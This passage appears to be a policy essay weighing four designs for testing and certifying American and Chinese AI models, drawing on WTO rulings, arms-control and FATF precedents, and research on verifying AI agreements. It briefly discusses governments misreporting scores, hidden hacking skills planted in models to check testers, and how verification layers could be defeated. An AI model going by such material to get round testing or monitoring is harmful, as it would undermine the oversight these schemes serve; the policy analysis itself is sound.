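The smallest change to Hassabis's plan would be to give other countries a place on the board of the Standards Body. The body's staff would write the tests, its own examiners would run them all, and the board would approve the pass marks. Foreign members would see the methods and the scores, but only cleared staff would see the questions. Because one team would examine every model in the same way, this design is the best of the four at catching a lab that cheats, provided the lab hands over its model.

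A few seats wouldn't give China much control. If the board had 22 members, like FINRA's, and two were Chinese, those two would decide a vote only when the other 20 were almost evenly split. Beijing would be endorsing decisions it could rarely change. Giving China a veto would solve that problem, but Congress would be very unlikely to let Beijing block a test for the American market.

A seat has some value even without a veto. A Chinese member could see whether the body judged American and Chinese models by the same terms, and could complain in public if it didn't. The US government has also reduced its control over a similar body before. ICANN, a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, worked under a contract with the Commerce Department from 1998 to 2016, with foreign governments in an advisory role. China disliked the arrangement but kept its networks in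 the system, because leaving would have cut them off from much of the internet. A Chinese lab would lose much less by ignoring the Standards Body.

Giving other countries seats on the board might not earn the tests special status in trade law either. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a standard is international only if it comes from a body open to at least all WTO members. A scheme that new countries could join only by invitation didn't qualify. An American board with a few chosen partners would probably fail for the same reason.

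### Common protocols that each state runs at home

In this design, American and Chinese specialists would jointly write a protocol that fixes the kinds of task, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts and the form of the report. Each side would write its own secret questions that fit the protocol. CAISI would test American models, and a Chinese institute, perhaps Shanghai AI Laboratory, would test Chinese ones. The governments would exchange scores, but not questions or unreleased models.

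They would first have to show that the two sets of questions were equally hard. Both could run their tests on the same open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. Suppose one of these models solves 50% of the American tasks and 70% of the Chinese ones. On CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, the Chinese tasks are easier by

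400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3) ≈ 147 points.

The two sides could then correct for the difference, or rewrite the questions until it disappeared. (The calculation treats all the tasks in each set as equally hard.)

Rivals have done something similar with far more dangerous technology. In 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, to compare ways of measuring the size of a blast. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty that limited the size of underground tests.

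Comparable tests don't prevent lying. A Chinese or American institute could run a sound test on a new model and report half the true score. The other side can catch much of this after release by downloading an open model or buying access to a closed one. If the home government reported that a model solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and the rival sees it solve 40 of 100 equally hard ones, the gap is about three times the expected random error, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. With only 20 tasks on each side, the same difference in success rates could easily be chance. A reliable comparison therefore needs many tasks, and a hard one can take months to build.

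Checking after release comes late, so a model that can break into banks might do so in the weeks before anyone spots the false report. Such checks also miss models that a lab or an army keeps for itself. To find those, governments would need some way to monitor the data centres where labs train and run them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) examine how states could check that others follow a rule requiring models to be tested before wide release. They describe six layers of checks. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against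 a government that is trying hard to cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful and argue that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology.

Critics of this design will ask why Washington should believe an institute that answers to the Chinese government, or why Beijing should believe an American one. Both governments have restricted their own labs' models out of fear that criminals or enemies would use them, so both want true results for themselves, even if they're tempted to publish false ones. This gives them a reason to test honestly, but less reason to report the results honestly.

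Trade law would favour the design if the protocol became an ISO standard. WTO rules presume that a safety rule for goods is not an unnecessary barrier to trade if it is based on a relevant international standard. ISO is also where China's 2025 action plan proposed writing technical standards.

### Mutual recognition of accredited testers

Governments could also leave the testing to specialist laboratories and agree which of them to trust. An international committee would write the specification. An accreditation body in each country would check that the laboratories there were competent, and every participating country would accept the certificates they issued. Moonshot could then have a model tested in Shanghai or Singapore and use the certificate to sell it in Texas. The laboratory would see the model and the full results, while governments and customers would see only the certificate and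 a summary.

The custody problem becomes easier because a Chinese developer needn't show its model to any American. But a testing laboratory that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and developers can choose the most lenient one. The accreditation bodies could instead assign laboratories to developers at random. They could also send each laboratory a model with a deliberately hidden hacking skill and check whether the laboratory finds it.

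The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the global ban, uses a check like this. It sends samples to designated laboratories around the world, and a laboratory keeps its designation by correctly identifying chemicals in regular trial samples. American and Chinese laboratories both belong to the system.

The record in cybersecurity is less encouraging, because even friendly governments want to do the most sensitive testing themselves. About 30 countries recognise each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards under an arrangement called Common Criteria. The NSA runs the American part, and China isn't a member. Since 2014, members have automatically recognised only fairly basic levels of testing, unless they have agreed a detailed common specification for the type of product.

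Washington has also started to reject Chinese testers of ordinary electronics. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, voted to stop recognising laboratories that China and other "foreign adversaries" own or control. If the administration won't let these laboratories certify baby monitors, it is very unlikely to let them certify AI models such as Kimi K4. Testers in third countries look like the only realistic option for now. Singapore is an obvious candidate, and it has already led joint tests of AI models in several languages.

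Trade law supports this design most clearly. The agreement on goods requires members to accept other countries' test results where they can, if they're satisfied that the testers are competent, and encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition. The services agreement allows recognition between some countries if others get a fair chance to join.

### Certifying states instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how countries oversee their AI developers. It would certify countries whose laws and regulators met those standards, and leave oversight of the models to their governments.

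The member states would write the minimum standards together, and each government would write and run its own tests. The organisation's auditors would examine each country's regulator. They might ask how many models it had reviewed, whether it had ever refused one, and whether its staff could explain why. They would see the regulator's rules and a sample of its files, but would not need access to any model. A government that let its labs cheat would risk losing its certificate.

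Losing the certificate would hurt a country's trade. Members would ban uncertified countries' exports of goods whose supply chains include AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other things that developers need. The organisation could make both policies a condition of membership, so a state would have to impose them on uncertified countries to avoid facing them itself.

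One of the paper's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews how well countries fight money laundering. The United States and China are both members, and reviewers faulted the United States in 2016 and China in 2019 for being unable to find out who owned many companies. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. So rivals will let outsiders review their regulators, though a powerful country can still ignore the findings.

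The United States might not earn a certificate today, because its testing is voluntary. China could fail too, because its compulsory tests mostly check the content of a model's output. Both would have to change their laws, and Congress would probably object to doing so at the request of an international body. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

If members may sell advanced chips only to certified countries, China would also expect certification to let it buy them. But American officials restrict those sales partly to stay ahead, a motive that would remain however well China supervised its labs. The presidents' November meeting suggests that American officials would not trade chips for better supervision. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, which he described as second-tier, remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, according to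 AsiaOne. Without the chips, China would gain mainly protection from an import ban. That could still be worth a lot, because China exports far more ordinary goods than AI models, and engineers will soon use AI to design many of those goods.

But it would also make the ban very hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether a washing machine's designer used an unapproved model, and banning all imports from an uncertified China would do enormous damage to the countries that imposed the ban. The members could begin with AI services and products that contain a model, which are easier to identify and more directly tied to the danger.

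Trade law limits this design most, because the design treats products differently according to where they come from. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's judges faulted the way it ran the scheme, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed other programmes if they were comparably effective. An AI ban would have a better chance if certification let each country reach the required level of safety in its own way. The gambling ruling would also count against a total ban on online services, because the judges treated a ban on supplying a service remotely as a quota of zero.

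### How far each design could bring China in

| | Submission | Acceptance | Incorporation | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American body with foreign seats | Necessary, and very hard for unreleased Chinese models | Likely only from close allies | Difficult while the questions stay secret | A minority of votes |
| Common protocols run at home | To the home government only | Limited to reported scores, with checks after release | The main aim | Over the protocol, not the questions |
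| Mutual recognition of testers | To an accredited laboratory, possibly in a third country | The main aim | Of the specification | Over the specification and who may test |
| Certification of states | To the home regulator only | Of another regulator's work as a whole | Of minimum rules, with tests left to each state | Over the minimum standards and certificates |

The American body needs the most from China at the first level, submission, where China has the strongest reasons to refuse. Foreign seats do not address those reasons. State certification avoids submission to a foreign examiner and gives members the most control, but the two governments would first have to agree on laws, audits and trade penalties.

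Common protocols could start much smaller. Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed on a format for a hacking test and each ran its own version on Kimi K3 and gpt-oss. Neither would have to reveal a secret question, and both already have the models. This would modestly extend the exchange Bessent described and wouldn't need a law, a treaty or a licence to export weights.

That modesty is also the main complaint against the exercise. Testing models that anyone can download wouldn't hold back a dangerous release, and a government could take part for years while refusing to set a pass mark. Mutual recognition would at least give a Chinese lab a certificate to show customers. But nobody can recognise a foreign tester's results without knowing how they compare with results from their own tests, so even mutual recognition would have to begin with something like the exercise on Kimi K3.
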